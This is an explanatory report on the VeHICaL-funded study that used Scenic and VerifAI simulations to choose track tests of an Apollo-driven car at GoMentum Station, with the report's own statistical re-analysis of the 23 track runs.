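# VeHICaL's Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles, from Simulation to Track

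## The question, the partners and the tools

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car driven by software. Developers test it in simulation and on closed tracks before it drives among other road users. Simulation is cheap and allows situations too dangerous to stage, but a simulated car may not behave as the real one does. Track tests use the real car, with its own sensors and computers, on real streets with a pedestrian dummy. These tests take people and time. In one 2020 experiment, about eight people spent half a day setting up a single scenario and another half day on some 25 runs. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes exhaustive real-world testing as costly, impractical and dangerous. Testers therefore have to choose a few tests to run on the track.

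The 2020 experiment comes from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* by Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), who chose their track tests by simulation. They wrote down one situation, a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing in front of a turning car, simulated 1,294 versions of it, and repeated seven of them with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They had two questions:

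1. Can simulation of this kind help in designing track tests? In particular, does a test that ends unsafely in simulation also end unsafely on the track, and a safe one safely?
2. How closely do the recorded movements of car and pedestrian in simulation match those on the track?

On the track, five of the eight runs of tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and 14 of the 15 runs of the other tests were safe. The simulated and real trajectories had broadly similar shapes but did not match closely enough to support guarantees about the real car.

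The two questions can have different answers. A simulator could place the car metres from its real path and still predict correctly that the pedestrian comes to no harm. In a near miss, though, an error of only half a metre could make the prediction wrong.

### The partners, the site and the funding

The ten authors came from two universities, a company and a motor club. Daniel Fremont, of the University of California's Santa Cruz and Berkeley campuses, and Sanjit Seshia, of Berkeley, had helped create the two main software tools, Scenic and VerifAI. LG Electronics' American research lab had developed the LGSVL Simulator, an open-source driving simulator that for this study contained a detailed virtual copy, or "digital twin", of one zone of the test site, GoMentum Station. AAA Northern California, Nevada and Utah, a regional branch of the American Automobile Association, managed the site.

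The site is on a former naval weapons station. Fremont and colleagues report that it has 19 miles of road, 48 intersections and eight testing zones on 2,100 acres, and describe it as the largest secure AV test site in the United States at the time. They worked in the "urban" zone, on mostly flat streets about 20 feet wide with speeds under 30 mph, so their results concern slow driving in town. The county's transport agency founded the site, according to Contra Costa Transportation Authority's *Secretary of Transportation Pete Buttigieg Visits Groundbreaking Vehicle Testing Facility* (2022), and AAA was still managing it that year. By 2026 the agency was both owner and operator, according to Haile's *Advancing Accessible Autonomous Mobility* (2026).

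Part of the money came from VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems), a US National Science Foundation (NSF) project led by Seshia. The award record, CPS-VO's *VeHICaL* (2018), lists award 1545126 as running from September 2016 to August 2021, but a later project slide, *VeHICaL* by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, gives the end date as August 2023. The award was $4.6 million over five years, according to TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016).

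VeHICaL studied machines that people and automation control together, such as a car that shares the driving with a human or a drone with a human operator. Engineers usually design the automatic controller and the human interface separately. The project aimed to design them jointly, with provable guarantees on the behaviour of the whole system. Its work covered mathematical models of such systems; computational techniques for learning, verification and control; sensor and interface design; and experiments with semi-autonomous vehicles.

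The track study is somewhat peripheral to this programme because it tests a self-driving car rather than the sharing of control between car and driver. It is connected to the programme through its tools. Project slides from 2019 by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, also titled *VeHICaL*, list Scenic and VerifAI among the project's open-source products and the work with AAA and LG at GoMentum as part of its industrial impact. VeHICaL was one of several sources of funding for the study. The others included further NSF grants, the US defence research agency DARPA, a road-safety research centre, the Berkeley Deep Drive programme and Toyota.

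### Scenic: writing down a family of tests

A tester who wants many variants of a traffic situation cannot simply scatter objects at random. Twelve cars with random positions and headings would face sideways or overlap. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, offer a probabilistic programming language instead: a language whose programs contain random choices, so that one program stands for a whole distribution of outcomes. In Scenic the outcomes are scenes, meaning arrangements of cars, pedestrians and other objects. Two lines already make a program:

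```
ego = Car
Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
```

The first line creates the reference car (the "ego") at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. The second puts another car 20 to 40 metres ahead of it and up to 10 metres to either side. Each sample from the program gives a different scene. The programmer can add conditions that must hold in every scene, or with at least a given probability. A program can be as general as "a car on the road" or as specific as one exact position.

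At first, Scenic could describe only the initial state of a scene. For the track study, its developers used a prototype extension that also describes how objects move over time.

A Scenic program defines a *scenario*, which is a set of possible tests with a probability distribution over them. A *test case* is one choice of values for the scenario's parameters, such as a delay of 10.5 seconds before the pedestrian sets off. A *run* is one execution of a test case, in simulation or on the track, and the same test case can give different runs. A *trace* is the time series recorded during a run, such as the positions of the car and the pedestrian.

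The programmer chooses the probabilities, and may base them on traffic data or make every value in a range equally likely, as Fremont and colleagues did for their pedestrian. If the values are equally likely, the share of failing tests doesn't directly measure how often the car would fail in ordinary traffic.

Scenic is still used in new work. Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, built a testing toolchain on Scenic because they judged it the most suitable mature language for generating scenarios with probabilities.

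### VerifAI: searching for failures

VerifAI is the toolkit that runs the tests. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A sampler picks values for the scenario's parameters.
2. VerifAI sends these values to the simulator, which runs the test and returns a trace.
3. A monitor checks the trace against a stated property and computes a score.
4. VerifAI records the parameter values of any violation in an "error table" for later analysis.

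In the track study, VerifAI also kept a table of the safe test cases, so the experimenters could look for tests that had barely passed.

This search for test cases that violate the property is called falsification. VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box. It only has to pass in a configuration and read out a trace, so it can work with many simulators. But it gets information about the car one run at a time, and Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* that a single run can take a minute or more.

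A sampler is active if it uses the scores of earlier runs to steer towards failures, and passive if it ignores them. Dreossi and colleagues classify sampling from a Scenic program's own distribution as passive, and this is how the track study describes its sampling.

In one such search, by Dreossi and colleagues, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. VerifAI varied the positions, the colour of the vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found a crash in which the vehicle was orange, a detail few people writing tests by hand would have thought to include. The car's neural network had failed to pick out the cones against the vehicle, and the lane change began too late.

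### Metric Temporal Logic and the robustness value

The monitor needs a property it can check mechanically. VerifAI takes properties in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for statements about how things develop over time. Its operators can carry time limits, as in "within three seconds the car brakes", but the study's main property needs only the operator G, for "globally", which means "at every moment":

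φ_safe = G(*dist* > 2.5 m)

Here *dist* is the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The formula requires this distance to stay above 2.5 metres throughout the run, so a run is unsafe if the distance is ever 2.5 metres or less.

A bare yes or no would treat a run that missed the pedestrian by centimetres like one that missed by ten metres. VerifAI therefore also computes a robustness value, ρ, whose sign tells whether the trace satisfies the property and whose size tells how strongly. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) builds the idea on a signed distance: how far inside, or outside, the permitted region a point lies. For a property with G, the value for the whole trace is that of its worst moment, so that

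ρ = (minimum of *dist* over the run) − 2.5 m.

Take an invented trace with only three points:

| Time | *dist* | *dist* − 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6.0 m | 3.5 m |
| 2 s | 3.1 m | 0.6 m |
| 3 s | 4.5 m | 2.0 m |

The smallest number in the last column is 0.6, so ρ = 0.6 m and the run is narrowly safe. If the pedestrian had been 2.2 metres away at the second point, ρ would have been −0.3 m and the run unsafe, no matter how large the distances were at the other points. Values near zero are especially interesting when choosing track tests, because a small error in reproducing the test can change whether the run is safe.

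### Apollo: the software under test

The car in the study was a Lincoln MKZ running version 3.5 of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo is a chain of modules that work as follows, according to the documentation for the slightly earlier version 3.0. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) into a list of obstacles. Prediction estimates how each obstacle will move. Planning works out a path for the car in space and time, and control translates the path into throttle, brake and steering commands.

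The planning module receives obstacles from the prediction module, along with their expected movements. A pedestrian missed by perception is therefore absent from every later module, and the planner may not treat a pedestrian as an obstacle if they are predicted to step aside. When the car does something dangerous, the cause can be in any of these modules, and we can't tell which from the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

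Apollo's prediction module runs when new obstacle data arrive, while its planning module runs at a fixed frequency, so small differences in timing can change which information the planner uses. The LGSVL Simulator feeds Apollo artificial sensor data instead of real data, so the same software drives both the simulated car and the Lincoln, though on different computers.

### Formal simulation is still testing

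Fremont and colleagues call their method "formal simulation", a name that is easy to misread because the method doesn't prove that a system is safe. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines formal methods as the rigorous mathematical specification, design and verification of systems. At their strongest, they prove that a system meets its requirements in every case the model allows. Formal simulation does use formal specifications. The Scenic program defines exactly which tests belong to the scenario and how probable they are, and the formula defines exactly what counts as unsafe. VerifAI then runs simulations to check whether the vehicle behaves unsafely in the tests it samples. Seshia and colleagues also mention the name "semi-formal verification" for simulation-based methods, which is perhaps better.

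One unsafe trace therefore refutes the claim that the simulated car is always safe in the scenario, but even a thousand safe traces do not prove it, because the next choice of values may produce an unsafe one. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which Fremont and Seshia co-wrote, makes the same point about VerifAI, noting that falsification is useful for finding counterexamples but provides no probabilistic guarantee about the system.

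Random sampling can support a weaker, statistical statement. Viswanadha and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for the chance that a randomly drawn test ends unsafely, and these intervals narrow with the square root of the number of tests. But even a very narrow interval would describe only the simulated car under the programmer's chosen distribution. Whether it holds for the real car depends on the simulator, the subject of the study's second question.

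A full proof isn't feasible for a car like this, mainly because its neural networks are hard to analyze mathematically and real surroundings are hard to model. Vin and colleagues get a partial proof by analyzing parts of the system separately. For an automatic emergency brake, they use the proof checker Lean to prove what they can from the manufacturers' guarantees for the sensors, then run simulations for the conditions those guarantees don't cover. With the same amount of computation, this gave them stronger guarantees than testing the brake as a whole. The 2020 study tested the whole car as a single system.

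### The claim to novelty

Fremont and colleagues believed they were the first to use a formal approach from written specification, through generating and selecting tests in simulation, to running a real car on a track, while systematically measuring the gap between simulation and track. Most of the individual steps had precedents. Other researchers had long built tests from crash records and recordings of everyday driving, so their tests were based on what had already happened to human drivers. The German PEGASUS project used such data to benchmark human driving and determine requirements for AVs. Neither approach specified its scenarios and safety properties in a formal language or generated its test cases from one.

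Scenario languages also existed. OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard, was then a file format for describing the moving parts of a simulation. The language most similar to Scenic was the Measurable Scenario Description Language from the company Foretellix. Fremont and colleagues considered it weaker than Scenic at handling probability and geometry. They also noted that it lacked open-source tools for testing and debugging. In 2026, Bartocci and colleagues still knew of no open-source program that could turn descriptions in OpenSCENARIO's newer, more abstract language into simulations that comply with them, and they wrote one. They also criticize Scenic for making users spell out how a situation unfolds when it would be more convenient to state only what should happen.

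Earlier work had also compared simulation with a track. Fremont and colleagues cite a report by Antkiewicz and colleagues, who tested an AV in simulation, on a closed track and in a mixture of both. Two members of that team also worked on the GoMentum study. The earlier tests came from a standard set, whereas the GoMentum test cases came from a computed search.

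## Evidence from simulation: finding and choosing the tests

### The virtual test site

Before Fremont and colleagues could search for failures, they needed a virtual copy of the streets where the real car would later drive. *LGSVL Simulator* (Rong, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes how LG makes such copies, called digital twins, from recorded data, mainly laser scans and photographs. The scans produce a point cloud, a large set of measured points that gives the position and shape of roads, kerbs and buildings. The photographs show what those surfaces look like. LG worked with AAA to turn such data into a three-dimensional model of part of GoMentum. The model runs in Unity, a video game engine.

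Apollo also needs a map of the lanes, lane boundaries and traffic signals. The simulator has tools for drawing these onto the model and exporting them in Apollo's format. During a run, the simulator sends Apollo artificial sensor data and moves the car according to the commands Apollo returns.

The twin copies the place but not the car or pedestrian moving through it. The pedestrian follows a script, and the simulator comes with what Rong and colleagues call a "basic vehicle dynamics model", which users can replace with a more detailed one. The virtual Lincoln may therefore brake or turn differently from the real one.

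Rong and colleagues present the GoMentum work as evidence that their simulator is effective at identifying relevant track tests. Three of them (Steve Lemke, Qiang Lu and Shalin Mehta) also worked on the track study, so this isn't an independent endorsement. They write of "thousands" of scenarios, but the study reports 1,294 test cases.

### The hesitant pedestrian

In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the street it is turning into. The pedestrian walks at 1 m/s, stops partway, and then continues. This is difficult for a self-driving car because the stopped pedestrian may be waiting for it to pass or about to move again.

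The Scenic program for this is short. It sets out the car and the pedestrian and gives the pedestrian a behaviour: wait, walk, stop, walk on. Three numbers in this behaviour are random, and every value in each range is equally likely:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Delay before the pedestrian sets off | 7 to 15 s |
| Distance walked before hesitating | 4 to 7 m |
| Length of the hesitation | 1 to 3 s |

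If the program draws a delay of 9 seconds, a distance of 5 metres and a hesitation of 2 seconds, the pedestrian sets off at 9 seconds, stops at 14 and moves on at 16. Across all the test cases, the stop can begin 11 to 22 seconds after the delay starts. The car's route stays the same, so the three numbers mostly determine where the pedestrian is when the car arrives.

### What counts as unsafe

The safety property is φ_safe = G(*dist* > 2.5 m), where *dist* is the distance from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The same *dist* leaves very different gaps in front of the car and beside it, because the car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper but 0.95 m from its side. If the car is treated as a rectangle, its front corners are √(2.1² + 0.95²) ≈ 2.3 m from the centre.

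| Pedestrian's position | Centre to edge of car | Gap when *dist* = 2.4 m | Gap when *dist* = 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly in front | 2.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| Directly to the side | 0.95 m | 1.45 m | 1.55 m |
| Off a front corner | 2.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |

A centre distance of 2.4 m violates the property in all three positions. At that distance, a pedestrian in front of the car is almost touching the bumper, especially since the gap in the table is measured to the middle of the pedestrian's body. At the side, the car passes with nearly a metre and a half to spare, which many people would accept on a narrow street. An "unsafe" run is therefore not necessarily a collision or even a near miss. At the corners, the property may be slightly too lenient, because half the width of an adult's shoulders is more than 0.2 m.

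The property also doesn't account for speed. A car that has stopped for a pedestrian gets the same score as one that passes at the same distance at 20 mph.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Berkeley, avoids some of these problems. It defines a collision as an overlap between the outlines of the car and the person, and scores severity by kinetic energy, so a faster impact counts as worse. Separate rules cover how much room the car should leave. The simple 2.5 m limit does have the advantage of needing only two positions, which the experimenters could also measure on the track.

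### The search: 1,294 simulations

VerifAI drew 1,294 test cases from the program and had each one simulated. About 2% of them, or roughly 26, were unsafe. Most of the unsafe cases formed one cluster with similar values for the three parameters, and the others were scattered.

Clustered failures make sense if the car fails only when the pedestrian is in a particular place at a particular moment. The scattered failures are harder to explain, but some may come from small timing differences inside Apollo, since two simulations of the same test case can have different results.

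The 2% failure rate, from 26 failures in 1,294 independent random draws, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3%. But the rate depends heavily on the ranges set in the program. If the pedestrian's delay could have been as long as 60 seconds, the car would have already passed in most tests, and the failure rate would have been much lower with no change to the car.

Fremont and colleagues argue that a few hand-picked tests would have missed the pattern. Simple arithmetic supports them if "hand-picked" means more or less arbitrary. When 2% of test cases fail, the chance that *n* random tests all pass is 0.98ⁿ:

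- With 7 tests, the chance of seeing no failure at all is 87%.
- With 25 tests, about as many runs as the team could fit into half a day on the track, it is 60%.
- It takes about 150 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and one failure would not reveal a cluster.

However, an experienced tester wouldn't choose at random. They would probably work out when the car reaches the crossing and time the pedestrian to be there, which could find the main cluster of failures within a few attempts. The scattered failures would be much harder to guess. No testers tried this in the study, so the claim is plausible but untested.

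The simulations also took little computer time. *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI* (Viswanadha, Indaheng et al., 2021) later reported completing 51 to 76 tests per half-hour session in a newer version of the same simulator. At that rate, 1,294 tests would take about 9 to 13 hours.

VerifAI drew its tests at random, without steering towards failures. This was enough to find failures in a scenario with three parameters. The study provides no evidence about the optimizing search, which should matter more when there are many parameters or when failures are much rarer than one in fifty.

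### Choosing seven tests for the track

The team chose seven of the 1,294 test cases to repeat with the real car. They wanted some that had failed, some that had passed but were close to failures, and some that were well away from any failure.

| Test case | Group | Simulated minimum distance | Robustness value ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F2 | Unsafe | 2.5 m or less | zero or negative |
| M1, M2 | Marginal | more than 2.5 m | positive |
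| M3 | Marginal | 5.85 m | 3.35 m |
| S1 | Robustly safe | 5.45 m | 2.95 m |
| S2 | Robustly safe | more than 2.5 m | positive |

M3 is marginal because its parameter values are close to those of tests that failed, so a slightly different delay or walking distance could turn it into a failure. S1 counts as robustly safe because the tests around it were safe as well, even though the car came closer to the pedestrian in S1 than in M3.

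A test with almost six metres of clearance can have neighbouring tests that fail, possibly because the car must either go first or give way. When it gives way, it may stop well short of the pedestrian, but a slight change in the pedestrian's timing may lead it to go first, which shrinks the distance by several metres. The robustness value would then jump between neighbouring test cases instead of falling gradually towards zero.

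People and equipment on a track can't reproduce a delay to the millisecond, so the real test will always differ a little from the simulated one. A tester who chose track tests only by looking for small positive values of ρ would have passed over M3, although a small timing error could make it fail.

The team also passed over some unsafe test cases because the track equipment could not reproduce them, so F1 and F2 are not a random sample of the 26 or so failures. If the failures that the equipment couldn't reproduce were also the ones that depended most on details of the simulation, the track results would make the simulator look better than it was. Two failing test cases are too few to check whether this happened.

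### Better search methods after 2020

The following year, in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha and colleagues tested the optimizing search by comparing three samplers on seven scenarios in CARLA, another open-source driving simulator. The Halton sampler spreads its tests evenly, regardless of earlier results. The cross-entropy sampler concentrates on values that have already produced failures. The multi-armed bandit sampler, which was new, was designed to do some of both.

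The bandit sampler divides each parameter's range into intervals and treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts. For each interval *j* it computes

Q_j = μ_j + √(2 ln *t* / T_j),

where μ_j is the share of tests in that interval that failed, T_j is the number of tests tried there, and *t* is the number of tests so far. It then samples from the interval with the highest Q. An interval scores highly if it has produced many failures or if the sampler has hardly tried it. After 100 tests, for example, an interval with 2 failures in 20 tests scores 0.1 + 0.68 = 0.78, and one with no failures in 5 tests scores 1.36, so the sampler tries the second one next.

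In these scenarios, the bandit sampler found more failures than Halton. It found slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but they were more varied. Running five simulations in parallel made the search about three to five times as fast.

The same work let VerifAI search for violations of several properties at once, ranked in a "rulebook", a graph that shows which properties matter more. In one experiment, the car had to keep its distance from each of five other vehicles at an intersection. With a ranking and parallel simulation, VerifAI found tests in which the car came too close to all five. When the experimenters merged the five properties into one, so that only a violation of all five counted, the cross-entropy sampler found no such test. A test in which the car came too close to four vehicles then scored no better than one with no violations, so the scores could not guide the sampler toward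 a violation of all five.

The results were less favourable in the IEEE AV Test Challenge, a 2021 competition in testing self-driving software in simulation. Viswanadha and colleagues entered ten scenarios for Apollo 6.0 in LG's simulator and ran each for 30 minutes with Halton and 30 with the bandit sampler. The bandit sampler did not find significantly more violations than Halton. They attributed this to failures being spread roughly evenly over the parameter ranges in many scenarios, so the sampler gained little by concentrating on particular regions. In the scenario most like the one at GoMentum, in which the car turns left while a pedestrian crosses, five of Halton's 60 tests violated the distance limit and none of the bandit sampler's 58 did. The bandit sampler also left parts of the ranges unexplored in some scenarios, possibly because it ran so few tests.

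The challenge entry found many problems in Apollo. The car got stuck at stop signs, hit the vehicle in front in a few dozen tests, and sometimes ignored pedestrians who were visible on Apollo's display. But some apparent failures had nothing to do with driving. In some runs, the request that tells Apollo where to go was never sent, and the car barely moved. Anyone counting failures in simulation has to sort out cases like these first.

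In another follow-up, *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation*, Indaheng, Kim and colleagues (2021) wrote 25 Scenic programs to test only the part of the driving software that predicts how other road users will move. They used five of the programs to test LaneGCN, a neural network. Its predictions missed the set accuracy limits in about 3% of tests in the easiest scenario and 51% in the hardest, where an oncoming car turned left across an intersection while the test car turned right. A failure in these tests clearly comes from the prediction model, whereas a near miss at GoMentum could come from any of Apollo's modules.

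### The end of LG's simulator

LG stopped developing the simulator on January 1, 2022, and left the Autoware Foundation, an organisation for open-source driving software, at the same time. According to the foundation's meeting notes (2022), LG's engineers had to move to areas "more strategically important to LG's business".

The source code stayed online, but the last release needs an LG cloud service to download maps and vehicles and to start simulations. LG promised to try to run the service until at least June 30, 2022, and had no plans to release the service's code. Volunteers began a replacement, *SORA SVL*, which runs on the user's computer and comes with saved copies of maps and vehicles.

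Replicating the 2020 simulations exactly would now be difficult, because it would require the GoMentum twin, a simulator release from that time, Apollo 3.5 and the prototype version of Scenic. The program would need small changes to run in current Scenic. Scenic 2.0 replaced the old notation for a range, `(7, 15)`, with `Range(7, 15)`, and made moving objects an official part of the language. It also let users write one traffic scenario for both CARLA and LG's simulator. Someone could therefore run the hesitant pedestrian scenario in CARLA fairly easily, but the different simulator, and probably different driving software, would make this a new experiment rather than a replication.

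### Scenic, VerifAI and their rivals in 2025 and 2026

Scenic and VerifAI are still being developed, although the simulator has been discontinued. Both had new releases in May 2026 on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Scenic now handles three-dimensional geometry, and researchers use it with other simulators. Ito and Azumi, for example, connect it to AWSIM, a simulator for the open-source driving software Autoware. Other researchers are trying to automate writing Scenic programs. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares large and small language models at this task.

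Recent work at Berkeley uses more than a single distance limit. The *ScenicRules* benchmark by Chang and colleagues has 19 ranked objectives, including avoiding collisions with pedestrians and keeping to the middle of the lane. Each violated objective adds 2ᵐ to the car's error score, where *m* is the number of objectives ranked below it. Swerving out of the lane to avoid a cyclist therefore adds much less to the score than hitting the cyclist.

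Later work also estimates how often a car fails, which a search for failures doesn't do by itself. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) added a method to VerifAI that simulates short pieces of road separately, such as a straight stretch or an intersection, and combines the results into an estimate for a longer route. It reweights the simulations of each piece to match the speeds and positions at which cars arrive from the previous one. For one property, the estimates for seven routes were within about 5 percentage points of those from simulating the whole routes. The largest error they single out, for another property, was almost 12 points. The method assumes that the car's decisions depend only on the current situation. That may not hold for software like Apollo, which tracks how obstacles have moved.

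The main alternative to Scenic is still OpenSCENARIO. Ito and Azumi explain that its 1.x versions describe one exact test at a time, while version 2.0 can use constraints to describe a family of tests. RoadLogic, a tool by Bartocci and colleagues, turns such constraints into simulations, usually in minutes. A logic solver first finds a rough plan that satisfies the constraints, a motion planner turns the plan into realistic driving, and a monitor checks that the result still matches the description.

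For example, to write the GoMentum scenario in Scenic, the experimenters had to choose ranges for the delay and the walking distance and hope that the pedestrian would often meet the car. In a constraint-based language, a tester could require that the pedestrian be in the crossing when the car arrives, and the solver would work out the timing. The solver would still have to predict when the car will arrive, which is difficult if the car is running software as complex as Apollo.

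## Evidence from the track: 23 runs with a real car

### The car and the dummy

The car was LG's research vehicle, a 2018 Lincoln MKZ Hybrid with electronic controls that let a computer steer, accelerate and brake, according to *Scenic and VerifAI*, webinar slides on the study by Seshia, Kim and colleagues (2020). It carried a lidar, three cameras and a GPS unit that could locate the car to about 2 cm using correction signals. An industrial PC ran Apollo 3.5, which used neural networks to find obstacles in the lidar data. When Baidu launched this version in January 2019, it claimed to have the first open-source system for "complex" driving in cities and suburbs, according to Engadget's *Baidu's self-driving car platform can handle parking and speed bumps* (2019). A system capable of that should easily handle a slow right turn past one pedestrian.

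AAA supplied the pedestrian, a soft, jointed dummy from 4activeSystems. A later data sheet for the adult model, 4activeSystems' *4activePA* (2024), gives a height of 1.8 m, a shoulder width of 0.5 m and a weight under 7 kg. The dummy can survive an impact at 60 km/h, and the maker intends it to look realistic to lidar, radar and cameras. Realism matters because a car might miss an unrealistic dummy but detect a real person.

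The dummy stood on a low platform that a motor pulled across the street. The team could program the platform to move, stop and move again, as the hesitant pedestrian does. 4activeSystems' current product page, *4activeSB*, lists an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², so the dummy would need about 0.3 seconds to reach its walking speed of 1 m/s.

### Starting the dummy at the right moment

Fremont and colleagues originally wanted the dummy to start moving when the car came within a certain distance of it, but the manufacturer confirmed that the platform couldn't do this. The researchers then tried estimating the distance and starting the dummy by hand, which was not accurate enough.

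They therefore rewrote the scenario so that the Scenic program uses a time delay, measured from the moment the car begins to move, instead of a distance. The platform couldn't start itself after a delay either, so someone had to start a countdown timer when the car moved off and start the dummy by hand when the timer ran out.

The countdown reduced errors in starting the dummy but left the test sensitive to the car's speed. A car that pulls away slowly still meets the pedestrian at about the same point in the crossing with a distance trigger, but arrives late with a time trigger. After ten seconds, a car averaging 4.5 m/s is 5 metres further back than one averaging 5 m/s, whereas a person who starts the dummy 0.3 seconds late puts it only 0.3 metres behind schedule. Automating the countdown would have helped, but a distance trigger would probably have helped more.

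Other test sites have found ways around the problem. *Advanced Test Tools for ADAS and ADS* (Albrecht, Barickman and Schnelle, 2021) describes how the US road-safety agency NHTSA uses software to coordinate dummies and robot vehicles with the car under test, which drives independently. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a platform at the University of Michigan's Mcity track that receives the car's measured state and adjusts its own movement to meet the test's starting conditions. Virginia Tech (2025) reported a test in which a platform automatically sent a dummy into the path of an automated pickup truck as it turned left. The researchers could repeat the test with different settings without worrying about human timing. 4activeSystems now offers triggering by GPS or light barrier on the type of platform used at GoMentum.

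### What a day on the track costs

The work took about eight people eight hours, or 64 person-hours, which is roughly 2.5 for each of the 25 or so runs. Each run lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Half of the person-hours went to setting up the scenario and calibrating the car and equipment, so a second day with the same scenario might take less work.

Even without set-up, running all 1,294 simulated test cases on the track at 10 minutes each would take 27 eight-hour days.

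### The results

The team ran each of the seven chosen test cases two to five times. In the table, F marks cases that were unsafe in simulation, M the marginal ones and S the robustly safe ones.

| Test case | Minimum distance in simulation | Minimum distance in each track run, in order | Unsafe track runs (2.5 m or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
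| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The two test cases that failed in simulation had five unsafe runs out of eight on the track (62.5%), including the only collision. The marginal cases had one unsafe run out of ten, and the robustly safe cases had none out of five. Both of these groups had passed in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe (93.3%).

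The collision happened in the first run of F1. In this test case the pedestrian sets off 10.5 seconds after the car, walks 4.5 metres, and stands still for 2.7 seconds. The Lincoln braked for the dummy at first, but while the dummy stood still, the car inched forward several times and eventually hit it. The minimum distance was 2.06 metres rather than zero because it is measured from the car's centre.

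Fremont and colleagues also estimated the time to collision in each run by dividing the dummy's distance from the car's centre by their relative speed. In the run that ended in a collision, the estimate never fell below 2.1 seconds, which implies that the car was closing on the dummy at about walking pace (1 m/s) or less when it hit. Hitting someone standing in front of the car is plainly a failure even at that speed, though a real pedestrian might have stepped back in time or come away with bruises.

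The first run of M3 was in some ways worse. In simulation the car had stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but on the track it came within 1.94 m, and the time to collision fell to 0.75 seconds, the lowest of all 23 runs. At that moment the car must have been closing on the pedestrian at 2.6 m/s or more. In the other two runs of M3, the minimum distances were 6.36 m and 5.73 m, close to the simulated value.

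Such large differences between runs of the same test case are common in the table. M2 ranged from 3.40 m to 14.38 m. S1, classed as robustly safe, passed its first run by only 29 cm and the others by more than 5 m. The runs don't show that marginal tests are riskier than robustly safe ones. Fremont and colleagues note that the only failure among the simulated-safe tests came from a marginal case, "as expected", but ten of those 15 runs were of marginal cases, so a single failure placed at random would fall on a marginal case two times out of three.

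### How much 23 runs can show

Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that they made few runs, but write that the runs "clearly demonstrate" how simulation can efficiently identify real-world failures. They give no confidence intervals or significance tests. The calculations below are this report's own and use the paper's published counts.

I used 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for small samples. For tests that were unsafe in simulation, the interval for the rate of unsafe track runs is about 31% to 86%. For tests that were safe in simulation, the interval for the rate of safe track runs is about 70% to 99%. The real rates could therefore differ a lot from the observed 62.5% and 93.3%.

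Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a split at least this uneven would arise by chance. If the simulated result made no difference, the six unsafe runs would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 23. There are 100,947 ways to place them, and 868 of these put at least five among the eight runs of F1 and F2. The one-sided probability is 868 / 100,947, or about 0.009, which is fairly strong evidence that the simulated result matters.

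However, this treats the 23 runs as independent, and they probably weren't. Runs of one test case share the same settings. Also, in six of the seven test cases, the first run had the smallest minimum distance. If order made no difference, this would happen in at least six cases less than 1% of the time. The person starting the dummy may have improved with practice, or something in the car's software may have changed between runs. It may also be a coincidence, since a long enough search through any table will turn up some pattern. The difference between the groups remains without the first runs. Three of the remaining six runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, and none of the other ten were.

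A more cautious method is to count test cases instead of runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, run each test case three times on the driving software Autoware and fail it if any run ends in a collision. If any unsafe run counts as a failure, F1, F2 and M3 fail at GoMentum and the other four pass. Of the 35 ways to pick three test cases out of seven, five include both F1 and F2, so the probability that both would be among the three failures by chance is 1 in 7, which is weak evidence. Even a perfect result, with only F1 and F2 failing, would have a 1 in 21 probability of occurring by chance. The number of runs per case also matters under this rule, because M2 had five chances to fail and M1 only two.

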